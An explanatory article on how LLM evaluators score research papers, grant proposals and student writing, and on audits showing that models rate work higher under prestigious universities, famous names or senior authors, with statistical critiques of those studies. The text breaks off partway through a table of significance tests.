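# Biases of language-model evaluators against research fields, authors and writing styles

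## How language models judge research and writing, and what counts as bias

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Its makers then train it further to follow instructions. An LLM evaluator is an LLM used to score, rank, review or screen someone's work. Conferences, universities, schools and research funders have tried using AI this way, and critics worry that the scores depend partly on who wrote the work, what it is about or how the prose sounds. Assessing this concern requires a definition of bias that distinguishes it from other grading errors.

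### What the model receives and returns

An LLM evaluator works from a prompt, the text that a person or institution supplies. A short invented one for a conference might read:

> Review the paper below for originality, soundness and clarity. List its main strengths and weaknesses, then give one overall score from 1 (very poor) to 10 (outstanding). Author: R. Castellan, Lakeside University. The full text follows.

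The model receives instructions, a scale, the author's details and the paper, and it returns a short written review with a number. It produces the number the same way it produces any other word, as a likely continuation of all the preceding text, including the line about Lakeside University. The program usually picks among likely continuations partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next.

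Real prompts are longer but have the same parts. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, took their instructions from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the exercise in which UK panels grade university research on a four-point scale for originality, significance and rigour. The request was "Score this article", followed by the article. They ran each article 30 times and averaged the scores. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 1,441 papers from two machine-learning conferences and asked for strengths, weaknesses and a rating. Their prompt also included an anchor for each possible rating, a paper that every human reviewer had given exactly that rating. They told the model to give a rating only to papers at least as good as that rating's anchor.

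Choosing whether to include an author line in the prompt is like choosing between single-blind and double-blind review. In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors don't know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. Langfeldt and colleagues came close to double-blind review by deleting author and journal details from the files, including the running headers. This removes one source of bias, but models can still be biased by topic and writing style, which can't be removed from a paper under review.

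### Where institutions use them

Conferences have gone furthest in using AI reviewers, mostly because they receive so many submissions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, about double the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The organisers added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review (King and Worthington, 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*).

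Much other use is unofficial. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with over 24,000 papers, assigned reviewers either to a policy that banned LLMs or to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said in an anonymous survey afterwards that they had used an LLM anyway. People tend to under-report breaking rules, so the true share may be higher. The survey is also a reason not to assume that reviewers follow journal policies. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains that the publisher Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to polish a report they have written themselves but tells them not to share manuscripts with AI tools. If followed, this policy rules out LLM evaluators at Elsevier journals.

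The main evidence on research assessment is British. The REF influences how the government distributes around £2 billion a year, and universities spend heavily on deciding which work to submit. University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* describes a study of 16 institutions, some of which were using generative AI to review and score their own research ahead of the 2029 exercise. By contrast, the University of Liverpool rules out AI for any REF decision, according to its *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation*. In a survey of nearly 400 staff, between 54% and 75% strongly opposed AI, depending on the part of the process. A Research England official said in December 2026 that the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI on its official panels, given the money at stake, according to Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment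 with AI assessment* (2026).

AI helps assess larger numbers of texts in schools. By February 2026, No More Marking had used a blend of human and AI judgement to assess nearly half a million pieces of writing by pupils aged 5 to 16, according to *Solving marking at scale!* (2026), the company's account of its own product. The Center for Assessment (2026) describes LLMs as a supplement to older automated scoring systems in large-scale testing more generally.

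Grant screening is the newest use and has caused the most alarm. In September 2026 it emerged that CRANE, a UK cyber security research network, had used AI to reject half the proposals in a funding call before any person read them. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) brought the story to a wider public. CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems* offered modest sums, about £580,000 in total and at most £50,000 per project. After criticism, the network agreed to redo the review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which backs CRANE, is moving more slowly with its own schemes and plans to start with a retrospective trial, comparing AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people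 made.

### Bias, and three things that resemble it

Bias here means a systematic difference in scores that the quality of the work does not explain. "Systematic" means that the difference points the same way across many papers. One strange score is not bias, and neither is random error, such as a model wavering between 6 and 7 on the same text. Averaging over repeated runs shrinks random error but does not reduce bias, because every run is biased in the same direction. No More Marking claims that having each piece of writing judged several times helps weed out "inconsistent and biased judgements". This should reduce inconsistency, but it cannot remove a bias that all the judgements share.

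Two other faults, leniency and bunching, are easier to see with numbers. Suppose three graders score four papers, two from a famous university and two from a little-known one. Suppose also that we know each paper's real quality on a ten-point scale, which we never do in practice.

| Paper | University | Real quality | Lenient grader | Bunched grader | Biased grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Famous | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
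| B | Famous | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| C | Little-known | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| D | Little-known | 8 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

The lenient grader adds two points to every paper. Each university then averages 8, so none gains an advantage, and a conference that accepts the best two papers still accepts B and D. The bunched grader pulls all scores towards the middle, which also treats the universities equally. Only the third grader is biased. It takes a point from each paper by the little-known university, so if the conference has one place left, B gets it over D, though the two are equally good. The biased grader is also the most accurate of the three, so high accuracy doesn't prove fairness. Its scores are off by half a point on average, compared with one point for the bunched grader and two for the lenient one.

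Language-model evaluators are often lenient. When Langfeldt and colleagues gave two versions of ChatGPT the full text of 58 articles, no article averaged below 2.89 out of 4. Some of these high scores may be deserved, since the academics had put forward what they considered their best work. The evidence from Zhu and colleagues is clearer, because they told GPT-5-mini to look as hard for weaknesses as for strengths. It still gave inflated ratings to papers that human reviewers had rated low, though it agreed more closely with the reviewers on papers they had rated highly.

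If an evaluator scores only weak papers too generously, an auditor who compares a group's average score with the human average can wrongly conclude that the evaluator favours groups that submit more weak papers. Comparing papers of equal quality avoids this mistake.

Not all models are lenient. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four current models to review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of the 800 reviews. The rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%, so severity seems to depend on the particular model (and probably the prompt) rather than being a general trait of LLMs. Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript, and the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of them. A model that misses flaws is inaccurate, but it is biased only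 if it misses equally difficult flaws more often for some kinds of author or field than for others.

Bunching can be extreme. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a 3 in 95.2% of the 1,740 runs in which Langfeldt and colleagues gave it articles as PDF files. It is an older model, and newer ones may use more of the scale, but bunching matters for any audit. A grader that gives almost everything a 3 will also give a 3 when someone changes the author's university, so an auditor learns very little from finding no gap. Langfeldt and colleagues also point out that an average over many runs, such as 3.05, means almost nothing until it is converted to a rank among the other papers. If most papers' averages are within a few hundredths of a point of each other, even a penalty that small can move a paper down many places.

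The meaning of "quality" depends on the task. ETS, the American testing organisation, notes that grammar and style are part of what many language tests are meant to measure, whereas in tasks about argument and reasoning they are often only indirect signs of good writing. Lowering a mark for clumsy English can therefore be correct in an English exam, but it looks like bias against the writer's first language when the text is a chemistry paper with sound experiments and a clear enough account of them.

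### Two yardsticks

The real quality of a piece of work is known only in invented data, so every audit (a planned test of whether an evaluator treats groups, topics or styles differently) needs a substitute for it. Researchers mainly use two substitutes.

One way to test for bias is a counterfactual swap, in which an auditor submits the same paper twice, first under an author at Lakeside and then under one at a famous university, with every other word unchanged. The test assumes that the altered detail has no bearing on the quality of the work. This is a mild assumption for a finished paper, since the text is identical. It is more contestable for a grant proposal, because a university's laboratories do affect whether a project will succeed. A larger limitation is that the method does not extend to research fields, because an auditor cannot turn a paper on medieval trade into one on protein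 folding and keep everything else the same.

For topics, auditors usually turn to the other yardstick, agreement with expert scores. If experts rate two fields equally and the model rates one of them lower, that suggests the model is biased. This assumes that the experts' scores measure quality and don't themselves favour some groups over others. Random disagreement among experts is common, but it is less of a problem because it averages out over enough papers. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which one committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that another had accepted. A preference shared by the experts does not average out, and King and Worthington list bias over authors, topics and methods among the known faults of human review.

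For example, the expert ratings of the Sheffield articles that Langfeldt et al. used came from colleagues in the same university school. They reviewed single-blind, so they knew whose work they were reading, while the models did not have that information. If a model had scored a respected professor's article lower than the colleagues did, the cause could have been the model's bias or the colleagues' deference, and it would be impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

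The problem is harder when the judgment concerns a study's topic. In one Sheffield case, the human review called a study's results useful where it was carried out but unlikely to be noteworthy elsewhere, while Gemini praised its "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that the models treated every topic as important, whereas academics in a field have views about which questions are interesting. Those views may reflect expert knowledge of significance that the model lacks, or they may reflect fashion. Judging a model by its agreement with experts assumes that they reflect knowledge.

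### The training-data hypothesis

The usual explanation for bias in LLM evaluators is training-data skew, meaning that some fields, groups, languages and styles appear more than others in the text a model learned from. King and Worthington include a version of this among the existing worries about AI review, which is that models learn from human writing to favour authors for their institution, seniority or fame. In EdSurge's *Is It Fair and Accurate for AI to Grade Standardized Tests?* (2024), a critic of automated grading in Texas similarly argues that such programs learn mostly from monolingual, white, middle-class writers, while more than half the state's students are Latino.

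People usually derive three predictions from this. First, work from elite institutions should score higher, because their names appear in the training text alongside prizes and praise, and a model that continues familiar patterns will tend to follow such a name with a better score. Second, work in well-represented fields should score higher, because the model was trained on more examples of good work in them. Third, writing that resembles the bulk of the training text or the model's own output should score higher.

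All three are plausible, but skew does not strictly imply any of them. A model trained on a lot of writing about a field has also been trained on a lot of criticism of it, and might grade that field more harshly. Langfeldt and colleagues doubt that models hold much information about individual articles, such as who wrote them and where they appeared. If they are right, models would have little basis for a prestige bias once the names are removed. The study's results still give the prestige hypothesis some indirect support. The models' scores tracked the human ratings about as well from a title and abstract as from the full text, and the researchers conclude that the models were guessing at quality rather than evaluating it. A grader that guesses from surface features could more easily be swayed by irrelevant ones, though these results also come from models of 2024 and early 2025.

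"Training data" can also mean two different things. Older essay-scoring systems learn from essays that people have already marked. If there are too few examples from one group of students, a gap can open between human and machine scores for that group. *Augmenting AI scoring of essays with GPT-generated responses* (2026) proposes adding synthetic essays to reduce this gap. A general-purpose LLM may need no marked essays. If training data causes its skew, the source is the vast amount of text from which it learned language, and its later training to be helpful could introduce further preferences. Developers of the leading closed models mostly do not disclose how they chose that text. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) complain in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* that this severely limits what outside auditors can check. Researchers therefore have to infer the cause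 of a gap from the scores, and a gap can have more than one cause.

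## Machine-learning papers reviewed under different universities and names

The prediction about elite institutions is the easiest of the three to test, because an auditor only has to swap the university. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) did this in *Justice in Judgment* with 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They chose six accepted and six rejected papers from each of 21 subfields.

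Each prompt contained the title, one author with one affiliation, the abstract, the full text and an instruction to be "extremely selective and critical". The model listed strengths and weaknesses and gave a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers used public rankings to pick eight stronger institutions (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Cambridge, ETH Zurich, TU Munich, Peking, Tsinghua and a Max Planck institute) and eight weaker ones, including Rostock in Germany, Savannah State in the United States, Midlands State in Zimbabwe and Gondar in Ethiopia. Every institution had one male and one female author, so each model reviewed each paper 32 times.

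The authors' names matched the country of the university, so changing a paper's university from MIT to Gondar also changed its author from, say, Liam Smith to Mohammed Bekele. A gap between the two versions' reviews could therefore come from the university, the country or the name. A strict counterfactual swap would have changed only one of these.

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most are small. Seven have downloadable weights, and the other two, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, were budget versions at the time. DeepSeek released its R1 models only in January 2025, although the paper states that all nine models were public before the conference's submission deadline in autumn 2024. Some models may therefore have been trained on the papers they reviewed. That would affect all 32 versions of a paper equally, so it cannot create a gap between universities,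 but it might make the ratings less responsive to the author line.

### Hard and soft ratings

A hard rating is the whole number the model outputs when it always picks the most likely next word, so it does not vary between runs.

A soft rating uses the probabilities behind that number. After writing its comments, the model assigns a probability to every possible rating, and the soft rating is the average of the ratings weighted by those probabilities:

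soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Here P(6) is the probability of a 6, given the prompt and the comments so far. Suppose a paper lists MIT as its university, and the model assigns probabilities of 10% to a 5, 80% to a 6 and 10% to a 7. The soft rating is 0.5 + 4.8 + 0.7 = 6.00. If the paper lists Gondar instead, the probabilities are 20%, 75% and 5%, and the soft rating is 1.0 + 4.5 + 0.35 = 5.85. The hard rating is 6 both times because 6 is the most likely number.

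In this example, the hard ratings tie and the soft ratings give MIT a win. MIT would still win if Gondar's soft rating were 5.99, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues rounded to two decimal places and counted any remaining difference. A win rate based on soft ratings therefore shows which side a model favors and how consistently, but not by how much.

### Results for universities

For each paper, the researchers compared all 16 versions from stronger institutions with all 16 from weaker ones. The table gives the results for papers the conference had accepted. Its last two columns give the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, that the stronger institutions won.

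| Model | Hard: stronger / weaker / tie (%) | Soft: stronger / weaker / tie (%) | Untied, hard (%) | Untied, soft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 / 67.4 | none | 77 | none |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5 | 49.8 / 29.6 / 20.5 | 70 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 / 6.2 / 78.5 | none | 71 | none |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 / 80.5 | 65.3 / 29.8 / 4.9 | 72 | 69 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 / 76.9 | 52.8 / 44.5 / 2.7 | 59 | 54 |
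| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 / 77.8 | 53.0 / 44.1 / 2.9 | 58 | 55 |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2 | 68.6 / 26.6 / 4.8 | 74 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 / 95.5 | 52.1 / 35.4 / 12.5 | 56 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2 | 56.8 / 27.7 / 15.5 | 61 | 67 |

All nine models favoured the stronger institutions, including on rejected papers. With every model, each of the eight stronger institutions won a larger share of its comparisons than any of the eight weaker ones.

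The size of the effect is harder to establish, because the paper and its appendices give win rates and significance tests but no average difference in score. The hard ratings allow a rough estimate. They are whole numbers, so the two scores in an untied comparison must differ by at least one point. If they always differed by exactly one, Gemini's prestige penalty (the score a paper loses under a less prestigious institution) would average 0.252 − 0.074, or about 0.18 points on the ten-point scale. The same calculation gives 0.13 for QwQ, 0.03 for Ministral and less than 0.01 for the two Llama models. Some of the published examples show two-point differences, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

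The significance tests make the effect look larger than this. For Llama 3.1 70B, the paper reports that stronger institutions won 90.5% of the time, but that figure excludes ties, and the tie rate was 97.2%. The confidence interval, from 71% to 97%, is about what 21 papers out of 252 would produce.

Any change to the author line could account for some of these differences in rating. When Gemini reviewed the same papers under MIT and under Cambridge, it rated 36 higher for MIT and 32 higher for Cambridge, so the label changed 68 ratings but favoured neither university. When the universities were MIT and Midlands State, it rated 83 papers higher for MIT and 11 higher for Midlands State. This contrast is the audit's best evidence of bias rather than random error.

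Names and countries do not explain the whole gap either. TU Munich and Rostock are both German and had the same two author names, but with Gemini as the reviewer, TU Munich won 26.4% of its comparisons against the weaker group, while Rostock won only 11.5% of its comparisons against the stronger group. Savannah State had the same author names as MIT but ranked last of the 16 universities with five of the nine models.

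Averaged over the models, the stronger group leads in all 21 subfields. Its lead ranges from 9.6 percentage points in neurosymbolic AI to 1.4 in neuroscience and cognitive science, where only three models favoured the stronger group. The ranking of subfields probably means little because each has only twelve papers.

Some reviews mention the affiliation. Gemini wrote that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints" and gave the paper a 6, compared with an 8 under Peking. QwQ wrote that ETH Zurich "is a good institution, so that's a plus". In another review, it wrote that Savannah State might not be a top institution but that this "shouldn't affect the review", then rated the paper a point lower than under Tsinghua. The opposite also happened. QwQ guessed that one paper might be the authors' first top-tier submission and rated it 8, compared with 7 under MIT.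 The researchers chose these excerpts as illustrations and did not count how many reviews mention the university. The reasons a model writes down also may not be what changed its rating.

### Does post-training hide a preference?

Ministral's hard ratings favoured the stronger institutions in 4.3% of comparisons, and its soft ratings did so in 68.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, hides a preference that remains in the model, but their data do not show this.

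Rounding alone would produce the same pattern. If a model lowered its soft rating by 0.02 points whenever the university was a weaker one, its soft ratings would favour the stronger university in every comparison. Its hard ratings would almost never change, because 0.02 points rarely turns a 6 into a 5. The two win rates would therefore differ hugely without any concealment.

In untied comparisons, the hard ratings favour the stronger institutions more than the soft ratings do in five of the seven models with soft ratings. This supports the same conclusion, because the hard ratings should favour those institutions less if post-training suppressed the preference in the final number. For Ministral the figures are 74% and 72%, so the two measures nearly agree once ties are excluded.

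A direct test would compare a model before and after post-training. Meta publishes both versions of Llama 3.1, so the comparison was feasible, but the audit used only the post-trained versions. The soft ratings are still useful because they are more sensitive. The two Llama models look almost neutral on hard ratings, but on soft ratings they lean in the same direction as the rest.

### From ratings to decisions

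A small average gap can still change the outcome for papers close to a cut-off. To see how often this happened, the researchers had four models rate the papers without an author, set a cut-off from those ratings, and counted the papers that crossed it when an author was added.

QwQ moved 21.4% of the 126 rejected papers up to acceptance under stronger institutions (27 papers) and 17.5% under weaker ones (22). It moved 3.2% of the 126 accepted papers down to rejection under stronger institutions (4 papers) and 7.9% under weaker ones (10). Both differences favor the stronger institutions, but the 21.4% overstates the effect of prestige because QwQ promoted nearly as many papers when the author came from a weaker institution. It seems to have rated papers higher simply for having an author.

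The two DeepSeek models did the reverse and demoted more papers than they promoted under either kind of institution. Only Gemini showed the pattern most people would expect, in which a famous university helps a paper relative to anonymity and an obscure one hurts it. It promoted 16.7% of papers and demoted 10.3% under stronger institutions, and promoted 10.3% and demoted 17.5% under weaker ones. All four models favored papers attributed to stronger institutions over those attributed to weaker ones, which is the comparison that matters for fairness between authors.

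The researchers say they set the cut-off at the 31.7th percentile of the ratings to match the conference's 31.7% acceptance rate. That cut-off would accept about two thirds of the papers, so they may have meant the top 31.7%. The number of papers near the cut-off, and so the number of flips, depends on which they used.

### Gender, seniority and publication record

For gender, the audit used four male and four female English names, each paired with both MIT and Gondar. The results did not consistently favour either gender. On accepted papers under MIT, QwQ rated the female name higher in 18.0% of comparisons and the male name higher in 12.2%. GPT-4o mini also rated the female name higher more often (10.0% to 7.8%), while Gemini rated the male name higher more often (14.7% to 12.5%). The researchers suggest that efforts to reduce social bias during post-training may overshoot in some models.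 This is a guess, and as with the masking claim, the audit can't test it because it included no model without post-training.

Signs of status had larger effects. The seniority test described the same author as either a senior principal investigator (the head of a research group) or an undergraduate. For accepted papers from stronger institutions, Gemini gave a higher rating under the senior author in 41.3% of cases and under the undergraduate in 4.8%. Llama 3.1 70B was at the other extreme, with 1.6% each way on the same papers.

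In the test of publication record, the author had either 100 papers at top venues or none. On accepted papers from weaker institutions, GPT-4o mini preferred the well-published author in 52.4% of cases and never preferred the unpublished one. On rejected papers from stronger institutions, QwQ's figures were 52.4% and 1.6%. The paper's text says the well-published author's win rate was at least 20% in every model, but the lowest rate in its table is 6.3%, for Ministral. The percentages are all multiples of 1/63, which suggests that each is based on 63 papers. The contrast between 100 publications and none is also far starker than most editors would ever see.

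The prompt asked about novelty, soundness, experiments and clarity, which are the same in both versions of the paper. An author's long record might be a reason to trust the reported results, since a reviewer cannot rerun the experiments. But if reviewers relied on it, a newcomer with a correct paper would lose points for mistakes that other newcomers have made.

### Earlier experiments

*Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had already found that famous names help. GPT-4o reviewed 500 papers from ICLR 2024 with the authors visible, then again with the affiliations or the authors replaced by famous ones. The reviews contained no score, so a second model turned each one into a rating. The share of papers rated 6 (borderline accept) or higher rose from 36.8% to 40.8% with universities such as MIT and Stanford, to 41.6% with companies such as Google and OpenAI, and to 41.2% with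 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun as authors.

The smallest of these increases is a net change of 20 papers, and Ye and colleagues report no significance test for it. Chance would produce a gap that large between two independent samples of 500 about one time in five. Reviewing the same papers twice is a more sensitive comparison, but judging whether the change is significant requires knowing how many papers moved in each direction. The test also didn't include a group of obscure universities.

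*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with effect sizes, on 1,220 economics papers: 1,000 from ranked journals, 100 from unranked journals and 120 written by AI models. Four LLM evaluators first rated every paper without names, on a six-point scale from definite reject to accept as is. Papers from lower-ranked journals got lower ratings, so the ratings reflected something related to quality, or at least to what top journals publish.

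The bias test used 27 versions of each of 330 published papers, 8,910 in all. One version was anonymous, six named a university and twenty named an author. Ten of the names belonged to famous economists, five men and five women, and ten were random. The table gives the main effects relative to the anonymous version, in points on the six-point scale. An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level.

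| Author line | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous male economist | +0.39* | +0.03 | +0.40* | +0.23* |
| Famous female economist | +0.29* | −0.04 | +0.35* | +0.18* |
| Random male name | +0.09* | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random female name | +0.10* | −0.08* | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22* | +0.12* | +0.12* | +0.11* |
| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15* | −0.08* | −0.02 |

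A famous male name raised GPT-4o mini's scores by more than 0.30 points, the gap between papers in journals ranked 51st to 75th and papers in the top 25. Famous names did not affect Claude's scores, but universities did. Compared with the anonymous version, an MIT affiliation raised scores from GPT-4o mini, Claude and Gemma. A Chulalongkorn affiliation lowered scores from Claude and Gemma but did not change those from GPT-4o mini.

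Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the lower ratings for famous women as a penalty, but the comparison does not isolate gender, because the five women and five men may also differ in fame. Random male names had no advantage over random female ones with GPT-4o mini, Gemma or Llama, and with Claude the gap was only 0.03 points. A famous name also had little room to raise Llama's ratings, which averaged 5.72 out of 6 in the first part of the experiment.

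The economics results show that the preference for prestige is not limited to machine learning. *Prestige over merit* (2025) also found it in a simulation covering three sciences. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, tested abstracts alone. They attached impressive CVs, unimpressive CVs or famous authors to abstracts from five preprint categories and also found systematic bias.

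### Newer papers and newer models

A later paper, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), concluded that identity had no influence, which appears to contradict these findings. Alharbi had two models review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 under prestigious affiliations, under obscure ones and with no authors, running every review three times. Alharbi removed the acknowledgements and reference lists because they could reveal the real authors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave average scores of 7.44 with prestigious affiliations, 7.38 with obscure ones and 7.43 with no authors. Pixtral Large's averages were 7.13, 7.08 and 7.11.

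The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because both of Alharbi's models rated the prestigious versions higher. The gaps were 0.06 and 0.05 points, within the range of 0.01 to 0.18 estimated above for the nine models of Macharla Vasu and colleagues. Alharbi treats gaps this small as no effect, but counting wins could make them look like a consistent preference. The study was also less likely to find a large gap, for two reasons. First, Alharbi invented the obscure institutions, so the models had no associations with them. Second, without figures or author names, both models gave clear rejects and clear accepts average scores between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' scores ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

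The papers in this experiment are recent, but the models are of the same generation as those in the earlier audits. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports a narrower test of models current in late 2026. Popov asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing quality of four unpublished texts from 0 to 10, and changed only the file name, for instance from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model scored each combination of text and file name 152 times. The test involved no universities or research papers, so it cannot show whether the preference for MIT persists in newer models.

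Current models still react to a name that has nothing to do with the text. On average, Claude and Gemini scored texts about 0.05 points lower under "Chen" than under "Sergey", while GPT showed no difference. Shifts on single texts were much larger. Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" and a book extract 0.35 points lower. Four texts are too few to show how common such shifts are, but with 152 repetitions they are not random error. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite also rated 68 papers differently under MIT and Cambridge. Those differences cancelled out across the sample, but some may be stable biases attached to a particular paper and a particular name. Deleting the author line would remove such biases, while averaging over more papers would only hide them.

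## One simulated journal across three sciences

In the nine-model audit of machine-learning papers, the author's name and country changed along with the university. Anthony Howell and four colleagues isolated the university's effect in *Prestige over merit*, released in September 2025 and revised in August 2026. They paired every invented author with every university and used only American universities, so neither the names nor the country could explain a gap between universities. They also used papers from outside computer science, in the physical, biological and social sciences.

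### How the journal worked

The ten papers were recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading general science journal. Four came from the physical sciences, three from the biological sciences and three from the social sciences. The 40 invented names, such as Katie Burns and Darius Mosby, signalled a gender and an ethnic group. Each name appeared with two elite universities, Harvard and Stanford, and with two less prestigious ones near them, including California State University, Stanislaus.

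GPT-4o mini acted as both editor and reviewer. As editor, it scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review (a desk rejection). As reviewer, it first received abstracts of recent PNAS papers in the field for comparison. It then gave its own score, wrote comments, counted the distinct problems it had raised and recommended either rejection or further review. Each of these five tasks had a separate prompt.

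The researchers repeated every combination 50 times. Ten papers, 40 names, four universities and 50 repeats make 80,000 responses per prompt. Versions with no author added 500 responses per prompt, for a total of 402,500 across the five prompts.

The method comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers invented CVs under different names and count the replies. An employer who received the same CV under two names would notice, so those researchers have to vary the CVs or send them to different employers, and part of any gap in replies may reflect those differences. A language model starts each new session with no memory of the last one, so Howell and colleagues could submit an identical paper 8,000 times per prompt, changing only the author line.

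The researchers removed the names and journal details from the ten papers and asked GPT-4o mini who had written each one. It answered correctly for six. The model had no internet access, and the articles had appeared too late to be in its training data, but the researchers think the titles and authors' names were already in that data, particularly where the work had attracted press coverage. They altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name the authors.

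Without this step, the model's existing association between a paper and its real author would have interfered with the effect of the invented one. Langfeldt and colleagues doubted that models hold much information about who wrote individual articles, but even a small model held such information for papers prominent enough for PNAS. Deleting the author line may therefore not be enough to make a review blind.

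### The size of the penalty

The simulated editor scored papers about 1.0% lower when the author came from a less prestigious university (an average of 81.7, compared with 82.5 for elite universities), and the simulated reviewer scored them 0.6% lower (72.0 compared with 72.4). The standardised mean difference, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), is about 0.08 for the editor and 0.05 for the reviewer, so the two groups' scores overlap almost completely.

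The gaps that Alharbi treated as no effect are nearly the same size, at 0.8% and 0.7% of the average score. Howell and colleagues had 40,000 responses on each side, enough to tell a gap this small from random error. But those responses came from only ten papers, each repeated thousands of times, so Alharbi's 165 papers are a better basis for judging how papers in general would fare.

Despite the lower scores, the reviewer raised about the same number of distinct problems, 8.5 on average, whichever kind of university the author came from. Less prestigious universities received about one additional comment in every 125 reviews, which the September version describes as a possible extra barrier to publication. Similarly, Alharbi planted errors in manuscripts and found that the models caught about as many under prestigious affiliations as under obscure ones.

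The table gives the effect of a less prestigious university in each field.

| Field | Editor's score | Reviewer's score | Reviewer's rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences (4 papers) | −0.5% | −0.5% | no change |
| Biological sciences (3 papers) | −1.1% | −1.1% | +1.6 points |
| Social sciences (3 papers) | −1.7% | −0.1% | no change |

The editor penalised the social sciences most, while the reviewer barely penalised them. Each field had three or four papers, so these differences may come from the individual papers rather than their fields.

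The simulated editor never desk-rejected a physical or social science paper, and its overall desk-rejection rate was 10.0% for every kind of author. The simplest explanation is that it rejected one biology paper almost every time and sent the other nine papers to review. If so, an author's university had almost no room to change the decision, and this part of the audit could hardly have detected bias.

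The estimates for the other two fields are zero with very narrow margins of error, so the reviewer's rejections, 6.7% of the total, also seem to have come almost entirely from the biology papers. In September the researchers suggested that biology depends on well-equipped laboratories, which makes a university's name a better guide to what its scientists can do. A simpler possible explanation is that only the biology papers were close enough to rejection for a small penalty to affect the decision.

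### Forty tests and the chance of a false alarm

The audit compared many groups on five outcomes, and making many comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. Each comparison yields a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so when there is no real difference, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

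One part of the audit ran 40 tests, comparing women with men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian authors with white authors, on all five outcomes, separately for elite and less prestigious universities. If none of these differences were real and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 87% (1 − 0.95^40), and the expected number would be two. The 87% figure assumes that the tests are independent, which is not quite true because they use overlapping sets of responses.

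A multiple-testing correction sets a stricter threshold to allow for this. The simplest version divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, here 0.00125, as the threshold for every test. This guards against false alarms but misses many real effects. The revision uses a less strict method, the Holm procedure, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. Once a p-value is above its threshold, that result and all the remaining ones are treated as non-significant.

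Eight of the 40 tests concern the editor's score, and they make a convenient short list.

| Comparison | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black authors, less prestigious universities | 0.00004 | 0.05 ÷ 8 = 0.0063 | passes |
| Women, elite universities | 0.0005 | 0.05 ÷ 7 = 0.0071 | passes |
| Women, less prestigious universities | 0.0009 | 0.05 ÷ 6 = 0.0083 | passes |
| Asian authors, elite universities | 0.013 | 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.0100 | fails, so the procedure stops |
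| Hispanic authors, elite universities | 0.228 | none | fails |
| Asian authors, less prestigious universities | 0.352 | none | fails |
| Hispanic authors, less prestigious universities | 0.466 | none | fails |
| Black authors, elite universities | 0.600 | none | fails |

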